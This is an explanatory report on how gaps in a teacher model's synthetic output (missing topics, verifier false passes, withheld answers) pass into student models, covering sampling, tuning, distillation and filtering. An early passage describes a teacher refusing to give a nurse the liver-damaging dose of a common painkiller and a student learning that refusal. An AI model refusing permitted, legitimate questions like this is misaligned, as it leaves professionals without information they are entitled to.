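# Inherited blind spots when one model's outputs become another model's training data

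## What an inherited blind spot is and how models come to train on other models' output

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other language models wrote. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. The text is called synthetic data, as opposed to data that people wrote or collected from the world. A student can gain much of its teacher's skill this way at modest cost, but it can also fail to learn whatever the teacher's text left out.

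A blind spot is something a model fails to produce, notice or say when its task calls for it. A general medical assistant that never encountered snakebites in training has a blind spot about them, but a model built to write chess commentary has none about gardening, because its task doesn't involve gardening. A student model, which is trained on a teacher model's output, inherits a blind spot when a gap in that output causes the same gap in the student.

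### Three forms

Suppose a teacher model writes a million medical questions and answers, and none concerns snakebites because no prompt mentioned snakes and the model never mentioned them unprompted. The dataset then has missing content, even though every answer in it may be correct.

Suppose the same teacher also writes small programs that work out dosing schedules. A verifier (a program or model that accepts or rejects examples before training) runs each program on a handful of dates. One program fails on 29 February, but no test uses that date, so the verifier accepts it into the training set. This is an unnoticed error, visible in the program's code but missed because of the verifier's blind spot.

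Withheld behaviour is something the teacher can do but declines to do. For example, the teacher may refuse to say what dose of a common painkiller damages the liver, even though a nurse would need to know. A student trained on such refusals may learn to refuse too. If the developer deletes the refusals as useless, the student gets no training data about overdoses, and the withheld answer becomes missing content.

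These cases look similar from outside because in each one the student fails on a question it should handle, but they need different repairs. Filling the snakebite gap requires asking the teacher about snakebites or adding material from elsewhere. The leap-day bug needs a new test. The painkiller answer may only require asking the teacher differently, since it already has the knowledge.

Refusals can also be missing from the training data. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several European universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that models wrote from a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. The pipeline starts with a passage and generates a question that the passage answers. Every question therefore has a confident answer, and a model that trains only on these questions learns to always answer. To prevent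 this, the developers designed 20% of the rows to produce a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

### Why an absence is harder to find than an error

A competent reader can spot an error by reading the example that contains it. If SYNTH had lacked its hedges, such a reader would have found only sensible questions with sound answers, because the defect would have been in the collection as a whole. Finding that kind of defect requires comparing the collection with a list of what it should contain, and the list has to come from outside the collection.

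Counting helps reveal omissions in a dataset. In the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA (2026) looked for explicit mentions of age, gender or ethnicity in samples of 3,000 items from each of several training datasets. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 99% of the items had none. No single item would have revealed this, because documents ordinarily leave out their author's ethnicity. Some text, such as a page of algebra, does not need demographic terms, so the figure is evidence of a gap only once somebody decides how often the terms should appear.

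If one example in a thousand contains an error that a reviewer would recognise on sight, a reviewer who reads 3,000 random examples will see at least one such error with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. To learn whether the data lacks snakebites, the reviewer must first think to look for them. Finding none in 3,000 examples shows only that they probably appear in fewer than about one example in a thousand. If they appear in one in 100,000, a sample of that size misses them 97% of the time, so the reviewer can't tell whether they are rare or wholly absent.

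### From the prompt to the training set

Developers start making synthetic data by choosing prompts, which they usually build from existing documents, questions or lists of topics, known as seeds. One of the datasets in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report for the same model, was made this way. The developers extracted informative factual statements from a cleaned copy of Wikipedia. They then gave each statement, with its surrounding text, to a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which wrote a question about it. Adding these questions late in the training of a smaller model raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from about 40% to 50%. Such a large gain from easy-to-produce data explains the method's appeal. But the method produces no questions about facts that Wikipedia lacks or that the extraction step left out.

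The effect of the seeds is easier to see in SYNTH because they are nearly all of its source material. Its core is a list of 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors class as vital. The 10,000 most important contribute all their structured sections, and the other 40,000 contribute only their opening summary. The pipeline then expands each seed a hundredfold, so the corpus becomes much larger but stays on the same topics. Models trained on it do well for their size on many tests but fall well behind on those that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the developers attribute to the limited set of seeds.

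Next, the teacher model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. The sampling settings affect how often it picks an unlikely token. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that cautious settings prune rare events from the generated text, which then becomes training data for another model. Information the teacher has learned can therefore appear only rarely in that data.

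The next step is filtering. For the data it used after pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text), NVIDIA discarded malformed examples and repetitive reasoning, and it checked some of the rest with compilers and numerical tests. Its internal audits also found teacher models whose answers leaned towards particular political entities or nationalistic narratives, so NVIDIA removed every example that matched a set of keyword and pattern filters. Such filters can catch a slogan, but they can't detect that a teacher has left an event out of a historical account, because there is no text to match. They may also remove neutral discussions that happen to use the listed words, which leaves a new gap in the training data.

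Critiques and preference labels, which models now also write for one another's training, pass through much the same steps.

### Hard and soft distillation

Distillation is training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Bucilua and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to compress a large model into a small one by having the large model label the small one's training data. Hinton and colleagues reformulated it in 2015 as training the student to match the teacher's probabilities. *KDFP* (2026) describes this history. Both versions are still used, and they treat rare material differently.

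Take a text that has reached the words "the rash was caused by", and treat each disease name as one token. The teacher gives measles a probability of 0.90, scarlet fever 0.09 and Kawasaki disease 0.01. Write *p*(*a*) for the teacher's probability of a word *a* and *q*(*a*) for the student's. In soft distillation the student sees all three numbers, and training reduces the distance between the two distributions, most often the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

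soft loss = Σ *p*(*a*) · log [ *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) ], summed over all words *a*

In hard distillation the student sees only a word *a*\* that the teacher happened to draw, and training makes that word more probable:

hard loss = −log *q*(*a*\*)

Averaged over infinitely many draws, the hard loss equals the soft loss plus a constant, so in principle the same student minimises both. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) gives this equivalence but notes that the two losses can produce different students when data is finite and the student has limited capacity. One reason is that a finite sample can miss rare answers. In the example, Kawasaki disease has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of never appearing in 50 draws. A hard-distilled student would then have no evidence from this passage that the disease belongs on the list, while a soft-distilled student would be trained on its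 0.01 probability every time.

Soft distillation does not fix a teacher's own gaps. If the teacher gives Kawasaki disease a probability of practically zero, the student learns that too. The student is also compared with the teacher only at positions in the training text, so the two are never compared on subjects the text doesn't cover. For some purposes, the choice between hard and soft distillation seems to matter little. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that hard and soft students memorised training examples at similar rates, with a 70% overlap in the examples they memorised. This finding is limited to memorisation and doesn't establish what happens to rare content.

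Developers often can't use the token-by-token comparison, because it needs the teacher's full probabilities and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that both models share. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which deals with agents that operate websites, notes that neither is usually available for the strongest teachers. When the developer has only the teacher's text, the student learns from the single token the teacher produced at each step instead of the full probabilities, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows.

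Developers who train their own teacher models can also have them guide the student on answers it has written. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Ultra, training over ten specialist teachers that guided the student token by token. This corrects mistakes the student makes, but the teachers can't give feedback on a line of thought the student never starts.

### Reuse, deliberate and accidental

Different developers often train models on the same dataset. NVIDIA, for example, publishes much of its training data, and others build on it. According to the technical report *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of the model's pretraining corpus comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from South Korea's SK Telecom whose English web text comes mainly from the same collection, with new synthetic data added from stronger open models. Much of the Nemotron collection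 is filtered human writing, so the 70% figure measures reuse and is a poor guide to how much of the corpus is synthetic. But the collection also includes web pages that models rephrased. A gap in the rephrasing can therefore pass into the training data of developers who never chose the prompts or saw the filter's output.

Developers now deliberately generate very large amounts of synthetic text. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of it for Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. The training mix held 20 trillion tokens, and the model was trained on 17 trillion of them. The developers give no percentage for synthetic text, but if all of it went into the mix, it made up about two fifths. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from web documents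 that a model had rewritten, for instance as questions and answers.

This kind of rewriting is a milder case than writing from nothing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which documents a model from the Russian company Yandex, distinguishes semi-synthetic data, which includes augmented web pages and corrected solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic data, which consists of tasks and solutions that a model made up from scratch. A rewritten page still takes its subject from a person. The rewriter can drop details, and whoever selects the pages can leave out whole subjects, but the teacher's habits have less influence on what the text is about.

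Deliberate use at least leaves records. NVIDIA's model card lists the seed data and the models that generated the text for most of its synthetic pretraining datasets. For several private datasets, however, it lists the model as "Undisclosed" or "Unknown".

Accidental training on model output is very hard to trace. Developers collect web pages by the billion, and models wrote some of them. The developers don't know which model wrote a page, what the prompt was or which outputs the site's owner discarded. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. An AI detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages, and on 35% of those published since ChatGPT appeared in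 November 2022. The 35% figure may not hold for the web as a whole, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew notes that these pages are not a random subset.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reports higher figures. It analyses 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. For pages wholly in English, the estimate is 32.8%, which differs from the other study's English figure by a factor of three, although both studies use the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, add a second detector for English, and correct for both false alarms and misses. It is hard to tell how much of the difference each choice explains. The correction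 is the better method in principle, but it uses benchmark texts to estimate how often the detectors miss AI writing, and the miss rate on web pages may differ. A fair estimate from the two studies together is between a tenth and a third of English pages. Neither figure is the share of AI text in any model's training data, because developers filter and reweight what they crawl.

The growth is also uneven, which matters for rare material. Visokay and colleagues rank sites by how well other sites link to them. In the most central group, 11.6% of pages contain AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central. Among the less central sites, they found a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. Sites like these plausibly hold the only written record of much odd, local knowledge. If a model writes such a page, the details its owner would have mentioned may never reach the archive.

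Models can then learn from pages that earlier models wrote, creating a loop. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the name model collapse to the loss of rare cases from the tail of the original data, which can happen when such training is indiscriminate. Gaps can also be filled. When intermediate tests of SYNTH exposed weak areas, its developers added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry to the seeds. Investigating a particular blind spot therefore means finding out at which stage the gap arose, and whether each later stage passed it on, enlarged it or filled it.

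## How prompting and sampling leave rare material out of a synthetic dataset

Suppose a teacher model would write about snakebites in one of every 2,000 documents, and a developer collects 10,000 documents from it. On average, five should be about snakebites, but there may be none even before filtering. The prompts may steer away from the topic, the sampling settings may suppress it, earlier tuning may have made the teacher less likely to write about it, or it may be missing by chance.

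### What the prompts ask for

A developer who wants variety usually builds prompts from lists, and a subject outside the lists appears only if the teacher model happens to generate it. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a study of how a small model learns grammar, varied its prompts with genres from a fixed taxonomy and words from a list of the 10,000 most frequent in a large web corpus. "Antivenom" is almost certainly not on that list. This hardly matters for grammar, but a developer who reused the method for a medical corpus would never ask about antivenom. For its synthetic textbooks, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) instead drew keywords at random from Common Crawl, so in principle any word on the web could appear in a prompt. But if keywords are drawn in proportion to their frequency, a rare subject stays about as rare in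 the prompts as it was on the web.

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of what prompts leave out. The researchers had ChatGPT write training data for programs that sort texts by topic. Their plain prompt asked for a New York Times article on a given topic, such as the federal budget. A richer prompt also specified a subtopic, a length, a style and a location, each picked at random from a list. The researchers used a classifier to estimate the location of the plain-prompt articles. It placed 68.01% of them in North America and 0.69% in Africa. At that rate, 10,000 articles would include about 69 set in Africa, an average of fewer than three for each of the 26 topics.

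Whether this is a gap depends on what the dataset should cover. The researchers labelled 100 articles from each set by hand and found that the real New York Times articles also leaned heavily towards North America. A developer imitating that newspaper might accept the imbalance, but one building a corpus of world news could not. ChatGPT's leanings did not always match the newspaper's, as its tennis articles favoured Oceania over North America while the real ones did the reverse.

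Naming a location in the prompt spread the articles fairly evenly across every continent except Antarctica, which was not on the researchers' list, but added little to their vocabulary. In sets with the same number of articles, the real articles used 70,800 different words, compared with 20,600 for the plain prompts and 21,400 for the richer prompts. Some of that difference may come from length, because the richer prompts capped articles at 150 words. But *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which tracks how vocabulary grows with the amount of text, also reports much faster growth in human writing than in synthetic text, whichever model wrote it.

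The accuracy of classifiers that Yu and colleagues trained is a rough measure of how much the lists recovered. On news, accuracy was 75.5% after training on plain-prompt data, 81.3% with data from the richer prompts and 83.8% with real articles, so the lists closed about 70% of the gap between plain-prompt and real data. On Reddit posts, the figures were 53.5%, 63.3% and 84.2%, so the lists closed only about a third of the gap. This may be because developers can list the places and subtopics of news more easily than the things people post about on Reddit.

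Newer pipelines control more features of the text, but their output can still lack variety in the features they don't control. *Privasis* (2026) describes a large collection of invented personal records. When its developers removed the prompt settings for record type and format, the records became much more alike in meaning. Even with those settings, the finished collection under-represents East Asian, Latin American, Hispanic and Mestizo people compared with real populations.

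Developers can close such a gap more easily when they can count how often each item appears. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) describes a pipeline that writes new text about the people, places and things named in a set of source documents. Names that were rare in the sources stayed rare in the synthetic text, even as its volume grew. The developers then added a step that tracked which names the pipeline had used least and generated more text about them. With this step, the dataset covered all the rare names adequately.

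Sometimes a model also writes the prompts. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write questions for a form of distillation in which the teacher comments on the student's own answers. The questions therefore determine where the student gets feedback. The training rewards questions that expose useful disagreement between teacher and student, but this reward alone can lead the model to produce the same few kinds of question, so the researchers reduce a question's reward according to how much of the batch resembles it. This penalty discourages repetition, but it only compares questions with one another, so it can't detect a subject that none of them covers.

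### What chance leaves out

Now suppose the prompts are broad enough that snakebites can come up. Let *p* be the probability that one document covers them, and *n* the number of documents, drawn independently. Each document misses the topic with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

P(absent) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The approximation is good when *p* is small. With *p* = 1/2,000 and *n* = 10,000, the expected number of snakebite documents, *np*, is 5, and the chance of having none is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the developer draws only 1,000 documents, *np* falls to 0.5 and the chance of having none rises to about 61%.

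The chance of missing a topic depends heavily on whether the documents' subjects are chosen independently. Suppose the snakebite developer works as SYNTH's did and writes 100 documents from each of 100 seeds, with the seed deciding the subject. The dataset still has 10,000 documents, but snakebites has only 100 chances to come up, so the topic is absent about 95% of the time. Generating more text from the same seeds would not change that figure.

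The formula deals with one topic, while a developer usually cares about all the topics that might be absent. Missing mass is the total probability of everything a source could produce that does not appear in a given sample from it. If topic *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected missing mass after *n* draws is:

expected missing mass = Σ *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, summed over all topics *i*

If a teacher model devotes half its documents to common topics and spreads the other half evenly over 10,000 rare ones, each document has a 1 in 20,000 chance of covering a given rare topic. After 10,000 draws, each rare topic is absent with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The common topics are almost certainly all present, so the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document's topic is new to the dataset, is about 0.5 × 0.61, or 30%. Doubling the sample to 20,000 lowers the missing mass only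 to 18%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 78,000 documents.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the idea of missing mass, the total probability of items absent from a sample, to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. His method for estimating it from the sample itself is useful in coverage audits. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues apply the idea to a model's training data. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A teacher model's knowledge of rare facts is therefore unreliable before it generates any synthetic data.

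### What temperature and truncation do

So far the software has drawn documents according to the teacher's own probabilities. Developers usually change those probabilities first, most often with a setting called temperature. The software raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of option *i* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*), summed over all options *j*

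Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely options to likely ones. Models apply temperature to each token in turn, but the effect is easier to see if the topic is a single choice between snakebites, with probability 0.0005, and everything else, with probability 0.9995. At a temperature of 0.7, snakebites have a weight of 0.0005^(1/0.7), or about 0.000019, while the weight of everything else stays close to 1. The share of snakebites falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 52,000.

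| Temperature | Share of snakebite documents | Expected number in 10,000 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 4,700 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 52,000 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 million | 0.0025 | 99.8% |

Treating all other topics as a single option exaggerates the loss. If the other documents are split evenly among 100 topics, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the share of snakebites only to about 1 in 7,200, and the chance that the dataset has no snakebite documents is 25%. If all topics were equally common, temperature would not change their shares. The loss therefore depends on how much rarer a topic is than the others. Real topics vary widely in frequency, so a rare one should usually lose some of its share.

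The grammar study with the 10,000-word list set its temperature to 0.7 "to encourage diversity". This setting produces more diversity than a temperature near zero, which almost always picks the likeliest token, but less than sampling from the teacher's own probabilities, which is a temperature of 1.

Truncation removes options altogether. The most common version, top-p sampling, ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, and drops the rest. In the earlier example, where the text had reached "the rash was caused by", the teacher gave measles a probability of 0.90. A threshold of 0.9 would keep only measles, so scarlet fever and Kawasaki disease could never appear. The same threshold would remove snakebites in the two-option version of the example, where everything else has a probability of 99.95%.

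Drawing more samples can make up for a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, a developer could bring the expected number of snakebite documents back to five by drawing about 260,000 documents instead of 10,000. More draws can't recover an option that truncation has removed, although the topic may still enter through another wording or later in a document.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that even a teacher model that perfectly matched its training data would produce too many common outputs if the software picking its tokens favoured likely sequences.

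Developers accept this loss because many of the unlikely tokens are bad. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the good and bad options mix. They stopped a model partway through a text, tried its candidate next tokens, let the model finish each version and had a second model judge whether the result was acceptable. At one step of a story by a Qwen model, they lowered the cutoff as far as the 80,000th token. The share of acceptable tokens fell sharply near the top of the list, but more acceptable ones kept appearing far down it, so any cutoff would have dropped good options or let in bad ones.

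They then tested whether the dropped options were useful. For the first two tokens of each text, they sampled only from options that the judge had accepted, then let the model continue as usual. These texts scored 0.40 on a measure of diversity in meaning, compared with 0.25 for top-p sampling at its best settings. Both scores varied a lot, but the direction of the difference supports the view that cutoffs discard usable material.

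Raising the sampling temperature makes rare outputs more likely, but it also produces more invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked a small open model for random strings of digits, a task where every valid answer should be equally likely and the researchers could compute each one's exact probability. A few three-digit strings were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. A higher temperature moved some probability to the neglected strings, but it moved even more to outputs that were not digit strings.

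The loss also builds up over a text. The researchers prove that if a model's token probabilities fall geometrically from the most likely token to the least, and nearly all its output must be valid, each point where several tokens are valid cuts the effective share of valid outputs by about half or more. Ten such points would leave at most about a thousandth. Real probabilities only roughly follow that pattern, so the result describes a tendency but can't predict the loss for a particular corpus.

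The model's ranking of tokens is sometimes good enough, however. When the task was to name a random US state, a cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step, not on which tokens were valid, achieved full validity and full diversity. The model had ranked every valid token above the invalid ones, but the standard cutoffs were in the wrong place.

### What preference tuning does

The probabilities in these calculations come from a model that has already been tuned. After pretraining, developers usually collect human judgements of which answers are better and train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows a model's output because raters prefer text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias.

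Their argument starts by splitting the rating of an answer *y* into its real merit and a bonus for being typical. They measure typicality by the probability *π*(*y*) that the model gave the answer before tuning:

rating = merit + *α* · log *π*(*y*)

Here *α* is the strength of the bias. The tuning they analyse maximises the rating but also penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a penalty of strength *β*. Among answers of equal merit, the best solution gives each a probability proportional to:

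*π*(*y*)^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

This is the temperature formula with a temperature of 1/*γ*. If *α* is 0.43 times *β*, tuning has the same effect as a temperature of 0.7, and there is an 82% chance that the dataset contains nothing about snakebites even when the developer samples at a temperature of 1. If the developer also samples at 0.7, the exponents multiply and the topic's share drops to about 1 in 5.5 million. Like the earlier temperature figures, these assume that the topic is a single choice. They also assume that a snakebite document is exactly as good as any other.

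To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated *α* was 0.57 when one base model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. But the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, so some of the measured bias may be a preference for good writing.

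*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more ratings don't remove typicality bias, because extra data only estimates the same preference more precisely. But it also reports that narrowing isn't inevitable, since a fine-tuned model can be more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

Typicality bias is also unlikely to be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from one family of open models at successive stages of training. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after it had learned to follow instructions from examples, and 10.8% after preference tuning, so most of the drop came before the model saw any preference data. The chat format may explain some of this earlier drop. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers that structure a conversation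 narrow a model's output considerably, even at high temperatures.

### How alike the outputs are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that tuned models repeat themselves and one another. The researchers collected 26,000 real user requests that have no single right answer and selected 100 of them. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered every one of those requests 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings in pairs. Similarity scores are near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

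When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto when asked for one for a self-help page. The researchers could not establish why models agree so much, but they list shared data and contamination by synthetic text among the possible reasons.

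Developers sometimes mix several teacher models, hoping that one will cover what another leaves out. If the teachers tend to favor the same outputs, they probably also leave out some of the same material, so adding teachers helps less than developers might expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the outputs are concentrated but dispute how much the similarity scores prove. Jiang and colleagues had noted that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a guide to the scale and not as a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score higher even when their ideas differ. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity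 of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

They also counted the ideas in 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 models, and 90.2% compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a thief, appeared in 4.5%. The answers still contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 excluding one model that tended to reply with brainstormed lists, but a small sample would seldom include a given rare one. A comparison that appears once in 2,150 answers has a 98% chance of being absent from a sample of 50.

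Nobody knows whether people would do better on these requests, since neither team has a human baseline. Time as a river is a very old human metaphor, and people might choose it almost as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. Results on narrower tasks are mixed. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people spread their word use more evenly than models when completing sentences, but one high-temperature Gemini setting beat people at word association.

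### Whether asking for variety recovers the tail

If the rare options are still in the model, a different prompt might bring them out. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. For example, a developer would ask for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of the usual single joke. The developer can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10. On the poem task, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity after preference tuning, while the usual prompt kept about a quarter.

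The clearest test of recovery uses questions with a known list of correct answers, such as "Name a US state". On 40 such questions, verbalized sampling produced more of the correct answers than the usual prompt did, and almost everything it produced was still correct, so it recovered real items as well as varying the wording. Models also seem to learn more from datasets made this way. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition maths problems each and a third model solve them. Small models averaged 32.8% on maths tests before this training. Training on problems from the usual prompt lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

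The probabilities themselves may contribute little. In that maths experiment, just asking for a list of problems already gave 34.3%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as a prompt that asks for all the answers, or somewhat worse. On simple questions, asking GPT-4o for everything covered 92.8% of the known answers after 100 responses and only 94.1% after 1,000, so a few answers were still missing.

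Open-ended writing is harder to assess because nobody has a list of every possible idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 15 models and 12 topics. One, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled an embedding-based measure of diversity. But when another model labelled the idea behind each metaphor, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify to about 35%. The share it could not classify roughly doubled, and those answers could be new ideas or merely obscure ones. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether the rewordings produced more of the rare ideas.

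Results for personas, short descriptions of an imagined author or reader, are similarly uneven. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that adding styles and personas to a list of topics made a corpus more diverse and improved the models trained on it. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) finds that personas make wording more varied only when the teacher is large, and that making them more detailed has no noticeable benefit. Even when a persona includes a job, a home town and a hobby, the teacher can still produce the most typical answer for someone like that.

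A more systematic approach is to make coverage the goal when generating personas. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the program that creates the personas, keeping versions whose personas vary more widely in traits and opinions relevant to the task. The resulting programs beat existing methods on six measures of diversity, including in new situations. Their personas also matched real human traits better than those from methods designed for that purpose. This is good evidence that a prompt generator can represent kinds of people whom ordinary prompting misses, although it can only vary personas along dimensions that a person or model has thought to include.

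The surest way to get a missing topic into a dataset is to name it in the prompt. A developer who asks for 20 documents about snakebites will get them at almost any temperature, but their quality depends on the teacher's knowledge of the subject. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, models asked about poorly covered subjects often give fluent false answers when they should indicate uncertainty. Asked about the bite of an obscure viper, a teacher may name the wrong antivenom with no sign of uncertainty. The dataset then includes the topic, but the developer has to rely on a filter to catch the error.

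## How filters and verifiers let a teacher's faults through

If a teacher model names the wrong antivenom in a fluent answer, the developer's next chance to catch the mistake is the filter. A filter can err by accepting a faulty example (a false pass) or by rejecting a sound one. Filtering therefore changes the mix of the data as well as the amount, as *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes.

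Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 answers about snakebites, of which 900 give a garbled dose and 100 name the wrong antivenom. The verifier compares doses with a table and catches 95% of the garbled ones, but it has no test for antivenoms. After filtering, 145 wrong answers remain among 9,145. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 1.6%, but all 100 wrong antivenoms remain, and their share of the errors has risen from 10% to 69%.

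Developers filter anyway because the overall improvement is usually worth it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, had a model generate 10 million arithmetic examples, 50 times the size of its own training set. A new model trained on all of them did worse than the model that wrote them. When a perfect verifier chose the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. Even a poor verifier helped. On a scale of verifier quality from 0.5 for random selection to 1 for perfect selection, the new model overtook the old one at about 0.6.

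### What verifiers miss

Different verifiers tend to make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and the verifier's verdict is its reward. Developers filter datasets with the same kinds of verifier, so the error rates are a useful guide, although the effects on training may differ. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key seldom accept a wrong one. Language models acting as verifiers do so more often. In one comparison on competition maths, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and a rule-based program accepted none. Software tests miss faults they don't trigger, such as the one that made the dosing program fail only on 29 February. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up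 to 28.9%.

A verifier can also miss a larger share of a teacher's errors when the teacher improves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini judge solutions to school maths problems without seeing the answer key. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. They attribute the increase to stronger models making subtler errors. Each percentage is based on roughly 70 to 170 wrong solutions, and the results for the three largest models were too close to rank, so the evidence supports a difference between small and large models but not a precise relationship between model size and acceptance rate.

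On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut the share of wrong solutions accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about one in seven correct solutions.

Developers can't use a verifier to measure its own false passes. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections to the answers its verifier had rejected. Throughout the retraining, the verifier marked about 3% of the answers delivered to users as wrong, but checking them against the answer key showed that between 14% and 32% were wrong. This was a single training run by a small company, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

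### A fault that teacher and verifier shared

The clearest evidence that false passes reach a student comes from image generation. In *What to Practice and What to Trust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the student and, as the teacher, a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to draw the right number of objects in the right places. Each training set had 1,000 prompts with one teacher image per prompt, and every student went through the same training.

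The main verifier, which the researchers call the box checker, uses an object detector to put a box around each object. It counts the boxes and compares their centres to judge positions. Wang and colleagues tested it by training students on the same prompts with either the teacher's first image for each prompt or the first image that the box checker accepted. They scored the models on 1,400 new prompts about counts and positions. The original model scored 56.8, the student trained on first images 84.8 and the student trained on accepted images 90.5. Verification added 5.7 points and lifted the student above its teacher, which scored 85.4.

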